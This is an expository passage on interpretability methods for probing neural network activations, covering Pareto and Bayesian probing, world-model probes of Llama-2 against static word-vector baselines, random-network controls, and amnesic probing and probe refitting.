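A description length adds a probe's errors and its complexity using a fixed weighting. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure the two separately. They train many probes on the same activations and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. If one network's frontier is higher than another's at every level of complexity, its activations are easier to read by this standard. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number, though Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting that number alone.

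For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm ‖W‖\*, the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix W. Training minimises

−Σ log p(tᵢ | zᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*

and raising λ forces the probe to be simpler. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffle the training labels and measure how many the probe can still memorise.

Accuracy or simplicity alone is easy to game. A researcher who cares only about accuracy will choose ever stronger probes, whose scores approach the information in the sentence and reveal nothing about the network. Considering only simplicity favors one-hot vectors, the arbitrary codes that identify each word, because a very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity. A lookup table of the tags seen in training already gets 86% of English parts of speech right. When complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot and fastText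 vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This comparison may favor the one-hot vectors, because training adjusted them along with the probe while BERT's activations stayed fixed, and the penalty covers only W.

Pimentel and colleagues blamed the task and switched to reconstructing a sentence's whole grammatical tree. On this task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, which has very little training data, BERT's 0.25 was still slightly below fastText's 0.27.

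The choice of complexity measure matters as much as the choice of task. If every activation doubled, a probe could make the same predictions with weights half as large, and its nuclear norm would halve even though the information would be no easier to extract. *Pareto Probing* raises a related objection to description length, which is that a researcher can always choose a prior over weights that makes a favoured probe look simple. The online code has no explicit prior, but the agreed architecture and training procedure act as an implicit one.

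### Information for a learner

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, argue that ease of extraction should depend on how much a reader knows about the task, and not on how complicated the probe is. Their reader is a Bayesian learner, who starts with a prior and updates it on a dataset d of labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(Z → T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | Z, d)

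where θ stands for the learner's beliefs. The first term is the learner's average loss, in bits, when predicting new labels without the activations, and the second is the loss with them. Both averages use the true frequencies of the data, so the measure reflects how much the activations really help this learner at this stage.

The counting probe is a learner of this kind. After four examples it assigns equal probability to both values of T, so its loss without the activations is 1 bit per label. The loss falls to 0.42 bits if the probe reads T's own slot, a gain of 0.58, but only to 0.58 bits if it reads the pair, a gain of 0.42. After eight examples the gains are 0.74 bits from the slot and 0.58 from the pair, and with more data both approach 1 bit. A layer that computed T from the pair would therefore add information for this learner, even though the mutual information stays at 1 bit. The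 data-processing inequality doesn't apply because the learner has to learn the true distribution from examples.

Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Suppose T and Z are independent fair coin flips, but the learner's prior gives them a two-thirds chance of matching. Its average loss when predicting T is 1.08 bits with Z and 1 bit without it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.08 bits.

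Pimentel and Cotterell measured this quantity at 50 training set sizes, from a single example to a whole collection of annotated sentences. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, provided the most information once data was plentiful. With very few examples, BERT and its relatives provided negative information about dependency labels, while fastText provided positive information, because a probe with a weak prior overfits high-dimensional activations. Random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText as the training set grew. Pimentel and Cotterell study such gaps between equally informative formats, which the eleven-language study of 2020 had to count as estimation error.

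The probes in this experiment were only approximately Bayesian, because Pimentel and Cotterell trained ordinary networks and used the single most probable setting of the weights. The curves therefore also depend on how that training went. They prefer their measure to description length because it converges as data grows, while description length increases without limit as labels are added. Dividing the description length by the number of labels would stop that growth, but it would also spread the extra bits needed for learning over so many labels that they disappeared. With either measure, the curve at limited data is the informative part.

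*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) restricts only the probe and ignores the amount of data. For a probe family V, the usable information is I_V(Z → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | Z), where H_V(T | Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach and H_V(T) is the lowest without Z. For logistic probes, the two versions of the xor network provide 0 bits and 1 bit of usable information. Usable information can rise through a network because a layer may carry out a step that no probe in V can, just as decrypting a message helps a reader who could not have decrypted it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the step only makes existing information more usable. If V already includes the layer's computation followed by any probe in V, usable information, like mutual information,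 cannot rise through that layer. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information.

### Choosing the reader

All these measures need a reader, a prior or a limit on data. A measure of ease has to give different values to the two versions of the xor network. Since both versions contain the same information, the difference must come from an assumption about the reader. Which assumption to choose depends on the purpose of the measurement.

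Linear maps provide a common standard for measuring ease of extraction. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that linear probes are easy to train, easy to compare across layers and hard to confuse with a network that solves the task itself. Networks can also be expected to suit linear probes because they contain many linear maps, and because layer normalisation, which rescales activations, may favour storing features as directions (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). Using a richer probe often changes little. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), for example, non-linear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions.

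Whether a larger probe outperforms a linear one may depend on the amount of data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and two-layer probes in 12 combinations of model and condition, using a score from 0 to 1. With 565 examples labelled by misconception, the two-layer probe did worse in 11 of the 12. With 15,384 examples labelled by concept, it did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The tasks also differ, so the amount of data may not fully explain the change. Still, if a linear probe seems sufficient on a few hundred examples, the larger probe could just have had too little data to learn from.

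The case for the network's own next component is that its later computations are what the activations are for. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose access to information is in question. Only the final layer of a typical classifier reads its input with a plain linear map, so linear probes are the right choice there and possibly nowhere else. They built a probe shaped like an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. It computes a weight for each pair of words,

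wᵢⱼ ∝ exp((A zᵢ) · (B zⱼ))

where A and B are learned matrices, and treats the weights as evidence about which words depend on which. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its grammatical tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT, or 90%, but did much worse on an untrained network. An earlier style of probe, which forces A and B to be equal, extracted only 23.

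The probe has the structure of an attention head but not the weights of a real one, so the 28.0 bits are what such a head could extract if it were trained to do so. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's actual heads instead, none of them produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. Testing a single component may also miss information that several layers in sequence could easily extract.

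Substitutes for the network's later layers can miss information that those layers could use. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had two language models guide an agent through grid mazes. They cut the models' written reasoning short at various points, recorded which of four moves each model then chose, and tried to predict that move from the activations at the cut. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a linear probe was right 80% of the time and a probe with a hidden layer 86%. The Jacobian lens translates activations into the model's vocabulary, using the average effect that small changes in them have on the final layer. It was right 27% of the time, when chance is 25%. The move being predicted was the model's own choice, so its later layers could evidently reach that answer, though they could also draw on activations from earlier in the text. The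 near-chance score therefore reflects the limits of the lens more than those of the network.

When the purpose is oversight, ease of extraction should be measured for a human analyst. The analyst has to find a variable with the labels and time available, even if the model's later layers could extract it easily. Labelled examples are often the main limit, so accuracy after training on a few examples is more relevant than final accuracy. The analyst must also think of the right variable. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, relabelling the pieces was enough to make the board linearly readable. Ease of extraction for an analyst therefore changes as people learn, since a format that seems unreadable can become easy to read once someone works out how it encodes the variable.

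A network's own components seem the best standard for claims about what it represents, because they don't change with the investigator's knowledge. They are also the most laborious standard to use, so a linear probe remains a sensible first test. But researchers go wrong when they treat its failure as final.

### What a linear standard can miss

The idea that networks store features as directions has a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a strict form of the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers but accepts that many features are close to linear.

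The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. A network with 64 activations reproduced 97% of sequences perfectly. It gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred, marked its position by the size of the vector, and layered these vectors on top of one another. This is similar to storing the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 0.472. No fixed multiplier recovers the last digit from every such number, but reading off the 4, subtracting 0.4 and multiplying by ten gives 0.72, from which the 7 can be read the same way. The network likewise outputs the symbol with the largest vector, receives it back as input and removes it, so that the next symbol's vector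 is now the largest.

Linear probes could not decode these activations, and neither could probes with hidden layers that had to output the whole sequence at once. A recurrent probe that produced one symbol at a time succeeded only when it received each symbol back as input before producing the next. A decoder that Csordás and colleagues designed for the scheme also succeeded. Adding hidden layers or recurrence to a probe therefore did not make up for lacking the right decoding procedure. This finding does not extend to networks with 512 or more activations, which stored each position in its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models, which have many features to fit into limited space, may also use onion-like formats, but they did not test this.

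Some features in language models are non-linear in a milder sense than the onion, where a linear classifier finds neither the information nor its structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in models doing addition. A linear classifier can still identify the day, because each of the seven points on the circle lies furthest out in its own direction, but it doesn't reveal that the days form a circle. A linear probe also can't output the day's number from 1 to 7, because the last day sits next to the first.

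Failed readouts are harder to interpret. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read a model's answer from its activations in 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own output matrix, applied to activations before the final layer, recovered the answer in 61, and a version with adjusted scales and offsets recovered it in one more. A probe with a hidden layer recovered it in another five. In one of these five, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 91% of the time, compared with 35% on a control task and 8% for the simpler readouts. The output matrix could not read the answer in that case, but the encoding may still be linear, because a freely trained linear probe might have recovered the answer from another direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It defines a "probe gap" as a non-linear readout's accuracy minus a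 linear one's, but its linear readout is also the model's output matrix.

Every decoder failed on the last five combinations, although adding a vector that selects the task still made the model answer correctly in 46% to 90% of cases. The answers may have been present in a format that none of the decoders could read, or the model may have computed them only in later layers.

A drop in a linear probe's score is similarly ambiguous. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that predict whether a statement is true and work best on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. It leaves open whether later layers lose the information or keep it in a form that is no longer linearly separable. The second explanation is more likely, because a language model's final activations almost always still identify the prompt.

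## Did the network compute the variable, or was it already in the data?

A linear probe can easily read a variable from a network's activations whether the network computed the variable or received it in an equally readable form, as the toy network with T in its third slot showed. To tell these cases apart, researchers also run the same probe on the unprocessed input or on an untrained network and compare the scores.

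### A hidden state in a few readings

Raw data can contain more information than it seems to. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates this with a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Suppose a system's state consists of n numbers and changes from step to step by a fixed smooth rule, but someone records only one number at each step. Each reading leaves out most of the state, but under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings determines the whole state, and the possible windows form a smoothly warped copy of the possible states.

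For example, let a point with coordinates p and q move 60° around a circle at each step, and record only p. The next reading is

p′ = p cos 60° − q sin 60°

so the hidden coordinate is q = (0.5p − p′)/0.866. If p is 0.6 and then −0.39, q was 0.8. Someone who trained a network to predict the next reading, and then found q in its activations with a linear probe, might think that the network had discovered a hidden dimension. But the same probe would find q in any two consecutive readings.

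This case is unusually easy because the rule is linear. Takens's theorem guarantees only a warped copy, so for many systems a linear probe on the readings would fail. If a linear probe on the activations succeeded, the network must have done some of the unwarping. Li and colleagues require this kind of comparison before calling a world model "learned". When the activations contain many more numbers than the input, the probe on the activations has an advantage, so Li and colleagues suggest a comparison with a random function of the input with the same number of outputs as the network has activations.

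### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

The best-known claim of this kind about language models comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a person's year of death. On names not used to train the probes, the probes had an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death across the models. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better.

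Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or also coherent representations of the real world, and took their results as evidence for coherent representations. They claimed to have found some basic ingredients of a world model, not a complete one.

They also saw that the probe's results could be misleading. Suppose the activations have a separate direction for each country, which records only whether a place is in that country. A probe could weight each direction by the country's average latitude and get a roughly correct latitude for every place. The network would then represent only countries, and the map would come from the labels used to train the probe.

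To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to place a missing country correctly relative to other places but get its absolute position wrong. They called this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

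### The same probes on fixed word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis without a language model. It kept the same names, training and test split, and type of linear probe, but replaced the activations with static word embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). These give each word one fixed vector, based on which words tend to occur near it in a large collection of text. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so nothing processed the name as a whole.

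The word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for place and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. When Barenholtz repeated the original experiment on Llama-2-7B, the scores were 0.87 for place and 0.78 for year of death. Simple word associations therefore account for more than half of Llama-2's score. Some of these associations have little to do with geography. For example, the vectors for eastern place names resemble those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the vectors for western ones resemble those for American universities.

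Averaging word vectors gives two places with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz avoided this problem by using Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. This comparison covers only the places and people that have such a vector.

| Representation | Place, R² (latitude / longitude) | Place, median error | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) | Year of death, R² |
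|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on places and come within 0.02 of Llama-2-7B's on years of death. But the comparison favors the vectors, because someone has already matched each name to the right place or person, which a language model must do itself, and because the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place data. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough, not as a fair competitor.

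R² also doesn't show a large difference in precision. Half of Llama-2's predictions are within 758 km of the correct location, about the distance from London to Zurich. Half of the predictions from the article vectors are within 2,448 km, roughly the distance from London to Istanbul. Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors, but its R² is similar. This suggests that Pythia makes more very large errors, since R² penalises those most heavily.

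### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Using the average coordinates of a place's true country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting when someone died from the century of their death alone gives an R² of almost exactly 1. Llama-2 scores below both. The correlations in the table's fourth column, which measure how well each representation orders places within a country, are all low. Within centuries, none of the representations orders people much better than chance.

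This is weaker evidence against a map than it seems, because about 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries, and even a perfect map would get nearly all of its R² from those differences. The order of places within countries is a better test. For latitude, the within-country correlation is 0.36 for Llama-2 and 0.07 for GloVe.

The low correlations may also understate what the activations contain, because a probe trained on the whole world mainly has to separate countries. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some geographic detail that neither country membership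 nor these word vectors supply. Barenholtz points out that this detail may still come from richer word associations.

In a harder test that left out a whole continent, every representation did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This result is hard to interpret, because a linear probe could fail on a missing continent even if the network accurately stored places as points on a globe, since longitude is not a linear function of position on a globe. When Barenholtz left out whole historical periods instead, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The transformers' scores are low, but they show some generalisation that the static vectors lack.

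### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why static vectors do so well. Let P(i, j) be how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) how often each occurs. Word embeddings approximately capture the main patterns in a table whose entries are

M(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

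which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that for the names of years this quantity depends only on how far apart the years are. Karkada and colleagues proved that the embeddings then vary along the timeline as a set of waves, some long and some short. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate the year, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line, and each shorter wave makes the estimate more precise. Their predictions closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

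The names of the months form a circle in the embeddings, and they still did after the researchers deleted every sentence that contained two of them. Many other words vary with the season, and their associations with each month are enough to put the months in order.

Places and dates affect which words people write together, so even simple statistics of a large body of text reflect some of the geometry of the world. Superficial statistics and a coherent map are therefore not entirely separate alternatives.

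"Already in the data" can also mean either in the input or in the training text. In the Takens example, the input itself contains the hidden state. A language model's input is a string of tokens whose arbitrary codes contain no geography, so a linear probe trained on the codes could not locate a place from tokens it had never seen. The static vectors acquired their geography from billions of words of text. Barenholtz's comparison shows that a much simpler method of learning from text produces much of the same result, not that Llama-2 copied the locations from its prompt.

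### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same control to two claims about internal states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found in *The Pain Axis* that the activations of 25 open models separate descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, other distress and neutral events. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.91 to 1.00, static vectors 0.85 to 0.88 and a count of keywords 0.73. All 25 models could also separate pain from intense positive experiences, but the static vectors were much worse at this (0.66 to 0.71).

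*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) decoded characters' emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed stories that never named the emotion. The original stories were unavailable, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written under the same rule. Averaged word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. Even a classifier built only from the vectors for the emotions' names was right 28% to 33% of the time. A story that can't use the word "desperate" can still mention the arrests and lost jobs that go with it.

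Barenholtz does not apply this baseline to causal or behavioural evidence, such as experiments in which changing an emotion direction changed the model's behaviour. Averaged vectors also can't test cases where one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. Barenholtz tested no transformer larger than Llama-2-7B. He does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

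### Networks with random weights

Comparisons with randomly weighted copies, like those made for ELMo and GPT-2, can also support a formal statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper proposes training the same probe on B randomised copies of the network and computing

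p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Linear probes could predict whether a film review was positive from every layer of BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat them. Random layers usually leave the words identifiable, which is often enough to guess the part of speech. The other layers therefore still contain this information, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, but do not make it significantly easier to read than random layers do.

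The same work tested a small Pythia model on Gurnee and Tegmark's places, this time randomising only the layers and keeping the trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. This suggests that the layers add some geographic information, but that much of it is already in the token embeddings.

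Probing a model before training gives a similar baseline. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that probes for three kinds of numerical comparison already scored 0.86 to 0.89 on the untrained model, probably because they had learned a value for each number from its token. A control with shuffled labels scored below 0.56, so it did not reveal this shortcut. Some abilities do appear during training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers injected artificial vectors into a model's activations and trained a probe to read out information about the injection. The probe's accuracy rose from 18% before the model was trained to 77% after 8.4 billion tokens.

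Random baselines also raise doubts about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on random networks and often got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

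*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, for finding a single direction that predicts a concept, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, for changing one fact about a subject without affecting others.

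The last result is less striking than it sounds because the baseline that did so well at editing facts was only partly random. Training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a unit-length direction has a learned component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point. Versions with fixed directions scored only about 0.56. Full training also did significantly better in 20 of the 30 comparisons on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders as such. That seems right, since a partly random dictionary can get most of the available score on several of those measures.

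### Predicting activations from features

All the probes so far predict a variable from the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction with what they call an encoding probe. It predicts the activations from a set of known features, such as each word's meaning and its part of speech. They measure the unexplained variance,

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total variation in the activations) = 1 − R²

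and then remove one feature and fit the probe again. The increase in UV is that feature's contribution beyond all the others.

This helps when features are correlated. Suppose a network's only activation equals some property w of a word, and a grammatical variable t has a correlation of 0.9 with w. An ordinary linear probe would explain 81% of the variation in t, although t has no separate effect on the activation. An encoding probe that uses both features explains the activation perfectly. Removing t leaves the unexplained variance (UV) at 0, while removing w raises it to 0.19 and removing both raises it to 1. The 0.81 that the features share shows up only when both are removed, which is why Shen and colleagues also remove features in pairs.

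In wav2vec2, a speech model, removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately (94.5%) than the speech sound (70.3%). In a version of the model trained to recognise speakers, the top layers were almost entirely about the speaker. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds there, even though the sounds accounted for hardly any of the variation.

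For BERT, removing the syntactic features raised UV even when the probe still had fastText vectors for the words. Shen and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words alone explain. But these features include a word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives as part of its input, so some of the increase may come from position rather than grammar. An encoding probe can separate a feature from its correlates only if the researcher includes those correlates, and it cannot show whether the network computed the feature or copied it from the input.

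A feature's share of the variation in the activations can also be a poor guide to how much depends on it. In Barenholtz's experiment on historical figures, the century of death accounted for less than 4% of that variation, but removing it left the probe unable to predict the year at all. A network's later layers could likewise rely on a small component of the activations and ignore a large one.

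## Does the network use what a probe can read?

A variable can be present in a network's activations and easy to read without affecting anything the network does. Take a network that receives two independent coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to output a. It has two hidden activations and one output:

h₁ = a

h₂ = b

y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂

A linear probe reads b from h₂ without error. But the weight from h₂ to the output is zero, so replacing h₂ with 0, 1 or 500 leaves y the same.

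Training does not necessarily clear out such leftovers. Write the second activation as h₂ = ub, its outgoing weight as v and the loss as L = (y − a)². Gradient descent changes the incoming weight u in proportion to

∂L/∂u = 2(y − a) · v · b

This is zero because v is zero, and it would be zero anyway because y already equals a. So the copy of b stays unless training uses weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step and would eventually erase the copy. Keeping b does not affect performance on the task itself.

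### Properties the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encoded information that their task did not require. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose among the three answers. They trained a second network on an equally large random sample of the full data, then probed both networks for tense, using other sentences in both tenses. They did the same for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

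In one kind of recurrent network, the probe identified tense 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs alone. Guessing would give 50%. Across four kinds of network and three properties, the largest difference between the two versions of a network was 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same kind of network started with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance and again about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

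The filter was imperfect. Its tense labels matched the probing benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" further along in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with 10 to 600 units did the task about equally well, but the smaller ones kept less information about the "c". This fits the theorems about memory, in which an agent discards useless distinctions only if something limits how much it can store.

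### Removing a property and watching the output

To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that every weighted sum the classifier uses becomes zero. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with h′ = h − (w · h)w.
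3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no more than a point better than always guessing the most common label. Then pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the network.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the weighted sum w · h is 2. Subtracting 2w from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted sum is 0.

Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels, and removing enough directions will damage any network. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

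| Property | Probe accuracy (best constant guess) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
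| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe easily found phrase boundaries, but removing the information about them made BERT very slightly better at predicting words. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it mattered. But they tested only six properties, and with so few, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence that BERT doesn't use everything a probe can read.

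Even phrase boundaries go unused only in this setting, where the input included the word BERT had to output. That is why BERT scored 94%. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts and ends lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers had a larger effect than removing them from most other layers. BERT may well use this information in the middle layers and then carry it through to the last layer.

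We can conclude very little from the result for dependency labels, because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves almost nothing to predict words from. With the word hidden, BERT predicted 4.67% of words correctly both when the dependency labels were removed and when random directions were removed instead.

The kind of damage can be more informative than the amount. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". A network without part-of-speech information would make mistakes like these, whereas general damage should not affect small grammatical words much more than other words.

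### What removal leaves behind

Projection removes only what linear probes can read. In the xor network that stores T in its third slot, the first projection deletes that slot, and the procedure then stops because a logistic probe can't predict T from the other two activations better than chance. Later layers could still compute T from those two, so the output may stay the same after the removal even if the network depends on T.

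Something similar seems to happen in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers recovered most of the information, presumably from non-linear traces or from the special tokens that the researchers left unaltered.

Projection can also remove too much. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency information had also removed other useful information. Even a high recovered accuracy is hard to interpret, because the retrained layer received correct labels that the original network never had.

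### Refitting the probe

Many researchers use a quicker version of this test. They delete the single direction that a probe found, then infer that the network used the variable if its accuracy falls a lot and that it did not if its accuracy does not fall. *Refit the Probe* shows that neither inference is reliable, because the network usually still represents the variable after the deletion.

Suppose that a network stores a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered activations reads y perfectly from the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first copy, but stays the same if they use the second. The activations still contain y in either case, so the experiment has not tested whether the network can work without y.

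The study trained five types of small network, each with four layers of 128 activations, on three tasks. In the first, the network reads zeros and ones and reports after each whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. In the second, it tracks the order of three objects as each symbol either swaps two of them or rotates all three. In the third, it reads nested brackets and reports how many are open. The study trained each type of network four times on each task, for 60 runs in all.

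After one direction was deleted, a new probe trained on the same layer had accuracy within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 runs. Deleting the direction nevertheless reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 5% on the other two tasks. The usual interpretation is that only the bracket networks needed their variable.

The study then repeatedly removed directions, up to 100, as in amnesic probing. It measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, so a loss of 100% means the network was reduced to guessing.

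| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss on the task | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Odd or even, LSTM | 100 | 86% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Order of three objects, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% (17%) | 98% | 2% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |

On the first two tasks, where deleting one direction had seemed harmless, nine of the ten combinations now lost at least 78%. *Refit the Probe* concludes that the networks do rely on these readable variables.

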